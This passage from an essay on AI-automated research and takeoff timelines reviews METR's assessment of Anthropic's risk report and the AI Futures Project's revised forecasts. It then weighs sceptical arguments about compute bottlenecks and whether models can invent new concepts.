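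METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Forecasts for the next two years

*AI 2027* originally described a takeoff of about a year, from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Its supporting forecast assumed that superhuman programmers would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast, and superhuman researchers 25 times as fast. Cotra's figure of two to three times is about half the first of these.

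The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since revised its dates in both directions:

| Forecast | What it expects |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | The same takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, and a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything |

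The November forecast, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. By its definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had given this an even chance of happening before 2029.

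METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%. They then tried several extrapolations. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the new figure, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while extending the trend in self-reported labour gains gives mid-2028.

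These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them depend on data from one company and the main one depends on METR's estimate. Other measures also suggest a slower pace, with the benchmarks and other quantities that *AI 2027* predicted advancing at only about 75% of the scenario's speed by July 2026. If AI reaches the superhuman researcher level in mid-2027 and beats top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year, gradient-trained models would have produced a takeoff within months. But the forecast gives at most about even odds that the second step will happen that soon.

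### Reasons for doubt

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster and co-founder of the company Mechanize, has long doubted that software alone can produce an explosion. In 2024 he and two colleagues estimated the returns to research in several areas of software. Whitfill and Wu summarise the results as imperfect and mixed, with r possibly above 1. For the chess program Stockfish, r was about 0.8, as in the slow case worked out earlier. Erdil also argues that historical data can't show what extra researchers would achieve without extra compute, because companies increased staff and compute together.

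METR's assessment is a first test of this, since AI labour at Anthropic seems to have grown much faster than its supply of chips. If the elasticity were 0.5, extra labour could at most double effective research, which barely allows the two- to threefold faster algorithmic progress that Cotra infers. An elasticity near zero would allow almost no acceleration. The inferred acceleration therefore counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck, provided METR is right about the cause and Anthropic didn't also give its researchers far more compute for experiments. It doesn't show that r is above the threshold, and Erdil could still be right that the acceleration will level off.

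Another objection, made in El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), was that human researchers had conceived every major architectural breakthrough since 2023, including long-context transformers and the use of extra computation at answer time. People had also chosen what automated searches could change and how to score the results. El Louadi also saw no sign of acceleration, only smooth scaling laws and rising costs.

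The claim about acceleration was out of date within five months, when Epoch AI published its measurements, but the claim about architectures has held up better. AlphaEvolve, DiscoRL and the others improved components, and Anthropic's evidence is about the speed of research, not where any particular idea came from. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so an outsider might not hear about an architecture that a model had invented. In any case, AI could automate nearly all research work before it had one idea as important as the transformer, and people could then test their own ideas much faster.

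Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, accepts that language models may become superhuman at the kind of research that AI companies already do. But this would only take the present method to its limit sooner. If that limit lies below superintelligence, the models would have to invent something outside the method to get there. Ruthenis doubts that they can, because AI's mathematical results so far, such as the proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, look like laborious constructions made from known pieces in predictable ways. On this argument, it is a bad sign that models produced such a big result before even a small new concept.

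The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to describe in this way, because it is not a counterexample and mathematicians have yet to distil its ideas. Byrnes has suggested testing whether experts must develop new ways of thinking before they can follow a result, as they must with great mathematics. He thought that AI's results had not required this. The Riemann proof will pass the test if mathematicians' work on it produces new concepts, but if that work produces only a shorter route through familiar ones, Ruthenis's description will fit after all. Even a pass wouldn't prove that a model can have such ideas alone, since Alpöge chose the line of attack.

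Recombination may be enough in AI research anyway. The transformer and EfficientZero both built on known ideas, and a system that tried every promising combination of published techniques could find more methods like these. Ruthenis is more likely to be right if the next paradigm needs a concept that isn't in the literature. But Ruthenis concedes that if models learn to produce new concepts in mathematics, they may soon do the same in AI.

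Byrnes treats language models as tools people will use while looking for the next paradigm, much as they use programming software. He says he mostly uses them to look things up, edit his prose and write an occasional short program. He adds that he hasn't tried them as partners in original research, so his experience shouldn't count as evidence. He also admits that he would probably have done badly at predicting their progress in mathematics and hacking.

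At the upper end of his estimate, 15 researchers would need two years to get from an obscure method to superintelligence. Tools that multiplied their labour tenfold would cut that to about ten weeks. The gain would be smaller if the researchers had to wait for training runs, or if models helped much less with an unfamiliar algorithm than with transformers, which their training data covers extensively. But if his estimate is right, models could greatly shorten the process by helping the people who discover the new method, even if they couldn't discover it themselves.
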